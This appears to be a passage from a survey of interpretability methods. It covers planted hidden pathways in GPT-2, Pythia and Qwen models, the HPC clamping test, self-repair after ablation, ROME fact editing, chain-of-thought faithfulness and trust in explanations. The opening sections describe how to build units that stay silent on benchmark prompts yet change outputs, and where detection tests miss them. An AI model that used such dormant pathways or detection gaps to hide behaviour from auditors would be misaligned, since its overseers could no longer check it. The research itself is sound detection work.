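Liu and Chen made such networks by adding hidden pathways to trained language models. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and carried out 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream in 928 configurations. One task was to make a verb agree with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are"). The other was to choose a pronoun of the right gender ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he").

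Each planted unit is in a layer after the one that the researchers patch. It computes

output = ReLU(u·x − t), with t = (largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt) + δ

Here x is the normalised input to that layer's MLP at the last token, u is a chosen direction and δ is a small margin. Suppose the largest value of u·x on the benchmark prompts is 4 and δ is 0.3, so the threshold t is 4.3. The unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt. If an intervention raises u·x to 5.8, the unit outputs 1.5 and can change the model's answer. Liu and Chen set the strength of most pathways so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation moves the logit difference by about 3.

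Each configuration has 24 planted units. Half respond to directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and half to directions in which they hardly vary. The pathways come in four types:

- *Silent*: the new units write directly towards a token's logit.
- *Hijack*: they drive one existing neuron.
- *Distributed*: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range*: they drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within the range of values it has on natural prompts, so only the combination is unusual.

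Checking units one at a time reveals the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, because at least one unit leaves its natural range when any of these pathways is active.

Liu and Chen test whether each intervention depends on the planted units by comparing its results with those pathways switched on and off. If it produces the intended answer only with the pathways on, they label it a wrong-mechanism success. They also call an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the final logit difference. For example, if the logit difference is 2 with the pathways on and −1 with them off, both labels apply. If it is 2 with them on and 0.8 with them off, the intervention is only pathway-dominated, because it would have succeeded without them.

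### The clamping test

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which pathways to switch off. Liu and Chen's test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), instead measures how much of a decision depends on later neurons leaving their natural ranges.

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. Do this separately for each answer.
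2. Carry out the intervention and record the logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat it, but clamp every later neuron to its range for the answer that the intervention produced. Any value outside the range moves to the nearest end of it. Record the new logit difference, LD(clamped).
4. Calculate

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD(clamped))) / median |LD on natural prompts|

An HPC of 0 means that clamping did not reduce the logit difference. At an HPC of 1, the reduction was as large as the typical logit difference on a natural prompt.

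Clamping separates the two cases in Grant and colleagues' toy network, unlike moving the patched vector to the nearest point in the convex hull. In case 1, unit 3 outputs 0.5, but it always outputs zero on natural inputs from class A. Clamping it to zero removes the whole score, so the network no longer answers A. In case 2, the score comes from unit 1, which outputs 0.25. It also outputs 0.25 on one of the natural class A inputs, so clamping changes nothing.

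### Distance from natural states is a poor guide

Liu and Chen compared HPC with measures of how far the patched activation is from natural ones. One is the distance to the nearest natural activation. Another, local-PCA distance, is the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations.

They scored the tests by AUROC, the same measure as Huang and colleagues' AUC-ROC. Here it is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a random genuine success, so a test with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score genuine successes higher.

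On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and pathway types. Wrong-mechanism successes were therefore usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance, which *reward-lens* uses to flag divergence, was inconsistent, scoring from 0.28 to 0.82 across both tasks. Grant and colleagues' approximate procedure was also inconsistent, scoring from 0.23 to 0.87.

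The table compares local-PCA distance with HPC. Its last column shows a variant of HPC that first moves each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations. This step can reveal unusual combinations.

| Model and task | Distance, visible pathways | HPC, visible pathways | HPC, in-range pathways | HPC variant, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
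| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

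The high scores for visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because Liu and Chen built these pathways to do exactly what HPC detects. They determined the right answer by switching units off, and clamping a silent unit to zero is almost the same thing. They describe these results as a sanity check and an upper bound. The in-range pathways are a better test, and HPC does much worse on most of them. The variant helps with the larger models, but it fails on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

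The exact figures are also somewhat unstable. The table averages scores over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions instead, HPC scored only 0.68 to 0.77 for visible pathways on GPT-2's gender task. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor changed some scores by up to 0.21.

### DAS often takes the planted route

Liu and Chen then trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. On the gender task, pathways that were visible in single units dominated 81 to 100% of DAS's successes in every model. In-range pathways dominated only 6 to 25%.

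The share also depended on the task. For subject–verb agreement, visible pathways dominated at most about 7% of successes in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS seems to use whichever route gradient descent finds more easily, and its success rate does not indicate which route it used. With silent pathways in GPT-2 small, it succeeded 91% of the time on the gender task, but the pathways dominated about nine in ten of those successes.

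Makelov and colleagues advise researchers to run DAS on the residual stream. They argue that a direction there can't be both dormant and able to change the output, because no signal from an earlier component can bypass the patch. But all of Liu and Chen's interventions were on the residual stream, and DAS still found planted units later in the network. Using the residual stream therefore protects against signals that bypass the patched component, but not against later units that natural inputs never activate.

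A penalty can steer DAS away from these units. Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss penalises divergence at the patched site. Liu and Chen instead penalise it in the layers that follow:

L(total) = L(DAS) + λ · D

D is the average relative distance between the later MLP activations and the surface on which natural activations for the intended answer lie, and λ is 5. On GPT-2's gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes dominated by visible pathways from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could usually find the genuine mechanism once the penalty discouraged it from using the planted route.

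The penalty didn't solve the problem when the search couldn't use the genuine mechanism. In restricted DAS, Liu and Chen barred the search from the 32 directions with the most natural variation and from the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. Without the penalty, restricted DAS still succeeded on 34.5 to 66% of the gender examples by using visible pathways. With the penalty, it succeeded on 17 to 41%, and planted pathways still dominated at least 92% of those successes. Liu and Chen have tested the penalty only on GPT-2 small.

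### What happens in unmodified models

These experiments show that DAS often uses a hidden pathway when one exists, but they don't measure how often trained networks contain such pathways. Liu and Chen therefore measured HPC in the original models, without planting any pathways. They added the John and Mary task for every model except Pythia-1.4B and counted the successes with an HPC above 1.

For whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, on average at most 0.8% of successes crossed this threshold in any model and task. In Qwen2.5-7B, almost none did. This is encouraging for people who use these methods, at least on simple tasks.

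Restricted DAS is a harder test because it makes the search avoid the best directions. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples when Liu and Chen excluded only the direction with the most variation and the usual DAS direction. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that networks spread information over many directions, so a success in an unexpected direction doesn't have to involve a hidden pathway.

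In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of successes on the agreement task had an HPC above 1, both when the search excluded one main direction (49 of 154) and when it excluded four (47 of 155). On the gender task, the share was 12 to 14%. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token, where only 2 of 808 ordinary DAS successes and no whole-activation patches had an HPC above 1.

Liu and Chen treat the Qwen cases as candidates for further study. The neurons were active on natural inputs and had only gone beyond their usual range. Without planted pathways, nobody knows the right answer, and clamping can exaggerate how much a decision depends on a neuron if later layers react to the clamping. Researchers also wouldn't normally bar DAS from the most promising directions, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary studies go wrong.

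Liu and Chen ran a positive control to find out how to interpret a low count. They applied the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The threshold caught 80 to 94% of those that used pathways visible in single units, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. In four of the eight combinations of model and task, it caught none of the in-range cases.

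If natural pathways are about as strong as the planted ones, the 0.8% result implies that visible pathways account for no more than about 1% of ordinary successes (0.8% divided by 80%). It implies almost nothing about in-range pathways, because even if every success had used one, the test might have flagged only 2.6% of successes, or none.

HPC can also miss a weak hidden pathway, which could decide the output when the alternatives are nearly tied and still have an HPC well below 1. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it doesn't detect pathways that run through attention or other positions, and it skipped about every other layer in the two largest models. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, so their low counts also don't show how often DAS finds a misleading direction inside an MLP, where Makelov and colleagues found theirs.

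In-range pathways may be harder to exploit. Liu and Chen had to make them ten times as strong to compensate for keeping each neuron within its range, and on the gender task DAS still used them much less than the visible ones. But trained networks often represent information in combinations of neurons, so a hidden pathway that arose naturally could well be in-range.

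## What ablations and weight edits reveal about the original network

A hidden pathway can make an intervention succeed through a mechanism that the network doesn't ordinarily use. Ablation can mislead in the opposite way, because removing a component that contributes a lot on a normal run may change little if other components compensate. A weight edit can also mislead, because it can change a fact without changing the place where the network stored it.

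### How researchers found self-repair

To check their circuit for the John and Mary task, Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads, which write the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to write the name instead. Wang and colleagues gave the name Backup Name Mover Heads to the eight that contributed most after the removal. On intact runs, four of these looked much like Name Movers, two attended equally to both names, and two copied the giver's name, which is the wrong answer.

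The backup heads made it harder to tell whether a circuit was complete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The two behaved alike after the removal of random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left them up to 3.09 logits apart (87% of the original logit difference). A circuit can therefore match the intact model well but poorly predict how the model behaves after heads are removed.

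They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learn to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't needed to produce it. Their paper, *The Hydra Effect*, names the behaviour after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

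McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The *direct effect* is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the model's chosen answer. The *total effect* is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also remove something that later layers use.

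In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Late MLPs lower the leading answer's logit in the intact network, and after the ablation they lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

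self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in many later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from arithmetic. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor drops to some smaller S′ and everything that remains gets amplified:

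change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 15 (an invented value), the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. That drop is less than half of the head's contribution, although no other component responded to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to this mechanism, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. It also depends on the replacement value, and zero ablation disturbs the scale most.

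Another part of self-repair comes from a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's effect and stop when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the studied head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But different neurons responded to different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple mechanism.

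They also offered a speculative reason to expect it. If the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error, then a later head will do a job that an earlier head has left undone. The Backup Name Movers support this idea, because they began to copy names when they received the input that the Name Movers normally read. But some basic kinds of head, such as induction heads, don't seem to get repaired, which is evidence against it.

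### Two mechanisms, one measurement

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head P adds x to the right answer's logit. A second component, N, opposes P by reading its output and adding −0.7x, so the net result is 0.3x. Ablating P also removes N's contribution, so the logit drops by only 0.3x. A researcher who took that drop as P's contribution would understate it by 70%.

A true backup can produce the same number. In the table below, x is 1, and the invented component B outputs 0 until P's output is almost 0, then outputs 0.7.

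| P's output | N's output | P + N | B's output | P + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Removing P completely lowers the output by 0.3 in both networks, but that 0.3 means different things for the original network. In the network with N, it correctly measures what P achieves on an ordinary run, since N's opposition exists only because of P. Adding up direct contributions would be misleading here, because it would credit P with a full 1. In the network with B, P produced the whole answer in the original network, and the ablation measured a network that had switched to another route. Complete ablation alone can't distinguish the two cases, but a half-strength ablation can, since it lowers the output by 0.15 in the network with N and by 0.5 in the network with B.

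### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of graded test in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, they found one or two "core" neurons responsible for a little over half of the preference for the right verdict.

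A core neuron has one activation on a statement, a(x), and another on its partner, a(x′). If m is the midpoint of the two and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), then setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has its partner's value. The formula shows that an ordinary ablation gives the researcher little control over the dose. Suppose the neuron is at 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 3. For the true statement, Δ is −4 and zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 3/(−4) = −1.5, which more than inverts the signal. For the false statement, Δ is 4 and the dose is +1.5, so zeroing the neuron makes its signal stronger than normal. Mean and resample ablation also give each pair a dose that the researcher didn't choose.

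Next they measured how a later unit responds. Holding the core at a given dose, they replaced the unit's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement, with that statement's core dosed to match. The unit's contribution E is the part of the preference for the right verdict that this swap removes. They fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes from sources other than the core, and γ is how strongly the core's signal acts through the unit. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it works against the core, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on.

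Of 81 units downstream of a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted only to the doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Across the four families, they explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at those two doses. A component like B, which responds only to a failure, would have produced a bend. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition was there before any ablation, and that removing the core merely releases it.

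Two further results support them. Units whose input weights align more closely with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that training built the coupling into the weights, although the same alignment predicts a unit's contribution on intact runs about as well as it predicts the slope. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed a line, all of them as counterweights.

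### What the dose account restores

If this is right, ablation regains some of its value as evidence about the original network. The compensation that seemed to come from an emergency system would be part of the normal computation, as with N in the table. An ablation would then measure a component's net effect, while a direct tally would measure what the component writes, and the difference between the two would also be information about the intact network.

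But a straight line doesn't prove that a unit was visibly opposing anything on the intact run. There, λ is 1, so the unit contributes own + γ. If own is 0.7 and γ is −0.7, the unit contributes nothing until the core weakens, and then it looks just like a backup. Its sensitivity to the core is present throughout. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature, however, do oppose the right verdict on intact runs. For example, one neuron's contribution in Gemma rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as they lowered the dose.

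The known backup heads in GPT-2 small seem closer to the silent kind. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by the effect of removing each one alone, the ranking separates the eight backups from the other heads with a score of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. When it ranks them by how much each head's importance grows after the three Name Movers are removed, the score is 0.94. Researchers therefore have to ablate components in combination to find such heads.

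The account also doesn't cover everything that people have called self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The suppression that normally opposes these heads faded gradually and was almost gone by the tenth removal, as the dose account would predict. Backup heads also contributed more. But when the experimenters left the retrieval heads running and only hid their direct output from the backup heads, the backup heads did not respond. They must therefore react to something that reaches them by a less direct route, which the dose account allows but doesn't explain.

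Its scope is also narrow. Apart from the GPT-2 test, the evidence covers only one true-or-false task and a single output token, and the units came from a list that Ahmad and colleagues compiled by searching for neurons and directions linked to words about truth. The line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, because responses level off beyond that. Many conventional ablations, including the zero ablation worked out above, fall outside this range. The fits also come from changing only the core, while the interaction effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured arise when the rest of the run changes too.

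Even a large, well-measured drop in performance doesn't show what a component is for. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models and tested every task with each circuit zero-ablated. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and kind. But removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs hurt performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs.

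Circuits made of single neurons, by contrast, were specific to their tasks but varied between examples. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. An ablation can thus show that the original network relies on a component for a task without identifying anything specific to how it does that task.

### When the model reacts to the experiment

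The responses described so far happen inside a network and mostly preserve its answer. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, found a response that changes whether an explanation looks faithful. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. People often read these steps as an account of how the model reached its answer, and the study tests whether the model uses them.

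Kang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, it would write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed 511 to 611 at the start of the second sum. If the model relies on what it has written, it should continue with 641. Over 256 problems, it did so 21.1% of the time for this step, and the average over five kinds of step was 39.3%. Even when it just had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number only about half the time.

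The altered text contradicts itself, because the line before still gives 511, and a model that checks its work may detect the error. A correct final answer therefore isn't good evidence that the written steps are mostly for show. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue after an alteration, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 cases they read. It carried the error through to a wrong answer in 2. In the other 14 it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, sometimes by inventing an extra step that made the wrong number fit.

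They then tested whether the alteration had changed the model's attention patterns. They recorded its patterns on 20 other, unaltered problems and imposed them on the altered runs, so that it attended to the changed number as it would to a normal one. The model now followed the change 73.3% of the time. To check whether fixing attention was enough to cause this, they also imposed patterns from 20 altered problems, and the model followed the change 14.7% of the time. Apparently, the model's usual attention patterns make it rely on the written step, and these patterns change when the step looks wrong.

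This control makes the result convincing for the step tested. The pattern was weaker on most other steps, and a model can probably add three-digit numbers without writing anything down. The 73.3% isn't a clean measurement of the original network either, because it comes from runs that combined two interventions, a changed number and substituted attention. The study does establish that a low score on an intervention test can reflect the model's reaction to the test. A change that contradicts nothing else in the prompt would cause less of a reaction.

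### How ROME rewrites a fact

Researchers have also used successful weight edits as evidence of where a network stores factual information. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for the location with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Li and Janson later modified. On the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", restored one activation from the clean run, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

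Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token (here the end of "Needle") recovered 8.7 points. MLPs mattered much more than attention at that position. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take a representation of the subject as input and output facts about it.

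To test this, they treated the second weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k\* is the activation that enters W when the model reads "Space Needle", averaged over various preceding texts. The new value v\* is an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris", which they find by gradient descent while penalising changes to what the model says the Space Needle *is*. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) then sets

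Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how often keys point in each direction. The edited weight matrix has the smallest total squared error on the other stored keys of any matrix that maps k\* exactly to v\*.

### How far an edit spreads

Least disturbance is not zero disturbance. For any other key k, the output changes by

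(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction on the right is the share of the full edit that k receives. For example, suppose that keys have two dimensions, C is the identity matrix, and the edit is made at k\* = (1, 0). An input whose key is (0.6, 0.8) then receives (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8)/1 = 60% of the change, even though its key is closer to (0, 1), which the edit leaves alone, than to k\*.

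Using the real C reduces this share. If keys along (0.6, 0.8) are common enough to make C ten times as large in that direction as at right angles to it, the share falls from 60% to about 9%. But C mainly protects directions that appear often in the sample text, so an unusual input can still receive a large part of an unrelated edit. A researcher who tests only on common prompts won't see this.

ROME is quite precise by the usual measures. After edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the new answer beat the old one on 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases. Meng and colleagues also tested related subjects for which the old answer was still correct. For example, after an edit to the location of one Seattle landmark, the model should still place the city's other landmarks in Seattle. The share of these prompts on which GPT-J preferred the correct answer fell from 83.0%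 to 78.9%, and the share for GPT-2 XL fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. These scores measure only which answer the model preferred, not by how much. The correct answer's average lead on the GPT-J prompts shrank from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points, so the edits also shifted predictions that they didn't overturn.

Longer texts show more of what an edit changed. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit had spread to other statements about Curie, as a new belief might, but it also led the model to produce new false claims. Volunteers found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent than those of a fine-tuned model. Edits also work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

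Later tests of edits have been stricter. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that researchers now check whether an edit carries over to facts that depend on the edited one. A separate test, QAEdit, showed that edits can succeed less often when people ask natural questions, let the model answer freely, or make several edits in a row. An edit that works on the prompt used to make it may therefore have taught the model a response to certain wordings more than a fact.

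### Where an edit works and where the fact was

Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best at about the middle layers identified by causal tracing, and took this as evidence of where the model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this agreement was between averages across facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a *particular* fact, editing that fact should work better at the layers where tracing shows a strong effect for it.

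They checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact and each of several layers, they recorded the tracing effect and how far ROME raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the possible rise. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

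Tracing may have predicted ROME's success poorly because that success varied so little. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored paraphrases or related subjects instead, and when they used other editing methods. They also changed the task, for example by erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing predicted success best when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which closely resembles the tracing experiment, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

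Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer didn't store the original fact. Suppose that two MLPs receive the same key for the Eiffel Tower. The one in layer 5 writes a vector p that means "Paris", and the one in layer 9 writes nothing. The residual stream adds their outputs, so the model answers "Paris". If we edit layer 9 to write r − p, where r means "Rome", the sum becomes p + (r − p) = r. The model then answers "Rome" every time, although the original fact is still stored in layer 5. Erasing the fact by editing layer 9 wouldn't show that it was stored there either, because layer 9 could write −p and cancel the output of layer 5.

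Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and some of them happen to. Meng and colleagues had earlier conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence about where training stored the fact. But because the edit leaves the later layers unchanged, it does show that those layers in the original network could already turn the edited layer's new output into the new answer.

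Tracing also has problems as a guide to where a fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and at layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". A model that reads from left to right has the same weights and the same activations on the shared opening words, "The Eiffel Tower", so the difference must come from what it does on the later words. Here tracing seems to measure how a particular prompt retrieves the fact, which can vary even if the place of storage doesn't.

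*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models with ones that fill in masked words. In both types, tracing and direct trials of edits still agree on average, identifying the early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. This supports a broad claim about where models look up facts and gives engineers a sensible place to start, but it doesn't show that an individual fact is stored in a single layer.

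An edited fact also does not have to resemble the one it replaced. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the rank-one form of ROME's update can reveal the edited layer, and that the edited weight matrix as a whole can reveal the changed relation.

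## How such explanations affect trust and mental effort

An ablation or a weight edit gives results about a changed network, and readers have to work out what those results mean for the original. Keeping both networks in mind could take extra effort, and readers who lose track of the difference may trust the original because of evidence about the changed one.

Suppose an auditor disables the component of a loan model that encodes an applicant's sex, finds that the decisions hardly change, and tells the bank that the model doesn't depend on sex. The bank will assume this is true of the model it uses. But other components may take over after an ablation, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, so the intact loan model could rely heavily on that component and still pass the auditor's test.

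Activation patching takes even more mental effort to follow because it involves a run on each of two prompts and a mixed run that never occurs in ordinary use.

Psychologists have some evidence that thinking about alternatives takes effort. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, describe an eye-tracking experiment in which people looked at one picture when they heard a causal statement, but at several when they heard a counterfactual one ("if she had done this, that would have happened"). The paper also reviews an experiment in which people had to say whether a system's recommendation would change if its input did. They were slower and less accurate than when they only had to predict the recommendation from a given input, and found the task harder. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) cites models of reasoning in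 which people simulate several counterfactual worlds to produce an explanation.

This research concerns imagined changes to events or inputs. A reader who imagines a different input still has only one network to think about, so the research doesn't show how much effort a second network adds.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Most experiments measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system or by counting how often they follow its advice. Neither measure shows whether the trust is deserved. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. One reader accepts only the 70 correct answers, while another accepts 70 at random, about 21 of which are wrong. Both readers follow the AI 70% of the time, even though only the first reader's trust is fully deserved.

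An explanation improves trust usefully if it helps people judge when to rely on a system. A plausible explanation can raise trust without doing this, whether or not it is based on an intervention. Lincroft and colleagues cite studies in which users wrongly assumed that a model relied on the parts of an input that an explanation had highlighted. Even machine-learning practitioners placed too much trust in tools that produce such explanations.

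### When an explanation tells people something else

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) call an explanation "socially misaligned" if it gives people a different kind of information than they expect. For example, people may think an explanation shows the information a model used to reach a decision, when the model selected that information after making the decision. The term comes from Jacovi and Goldberg.

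Hase and colleagues apply the idea to explanations that rank words by how much the model's confidence changes when someone removes them. Hooker and colleagues object that removal leaves gaps unfamiliar to the network. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a given trained network, there is no doubt what caused a drop in confidence, since the researcher replaced the words and the prediction changed. A network trained on text with gaps would be a different network. The measurement is therefore correct, and the problem is how people interpret it.

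They argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But training teaches a model little about inputs unlike any it has seen, so its output on them depends heavily on its random starting weights and on choices its designers made for other reasons. Their example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, which never appeared in training:

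importance(word) = f(word) − f(mask)

Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "brilliant" a 95% chance of being positive, but the first happens to give the mask a 50% chance and the second gives it 90%. The importance of "brilliant" is then 45 percentage points in the first model and 5 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

Counterfactual Training teaches a model to handle missing words by adding a second copy of each training example, with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. It made models up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on inputs with missing words, but lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

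It also made many explanations look worse. When one method was used to choose the most important words, deleting them lowered confidence by up to 24 points less in the retrained models than in the ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues think the ordinary models only seemed easier to explain, because unfamiliar gaps can easily push their confidence to an extreme. An intervention can therefore produce an impressive result partly because the altered input is unfamiliar to the network.

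Hase and colleagues assume a typical person who has heard that an explanation identifies the words that were "important" to a decision. They did not ask people what they expect from one. They also can't guarantee that their training removes all influence of the random starting weights. Like any retraining, the training changes the model.

Their argument about changed inputs seems to apply to changed activations too. Readers of a patching result probably expect to learn how training made the network work. If the patch activates a hidden pathway, the result depends on a response that training never shaped. Retraining the network could bring the explanation into line with what readers expect, but telling them what the intervention measured could do the same without changing the network.

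### Experiments with changed inputs

Most experiments on how people respond to counterfactual explanations vary what goes into a model and leave the model alone. Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a simulated app that estimates whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app used a standard formula with five inputs, such as weight and units of alcohol. In 40 practice questions, participants answered and then saw the app's decision, which came with one of three messages:

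- *Counterfactual*: with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit.
- *Causal*: John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- *Control*: John is over the limit.

They then answered 40 more questions without any messages or feedback. The table gives accuracy over all 80 questions and total scores on two eight-item questionnaires, out of 40 each.

| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
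|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

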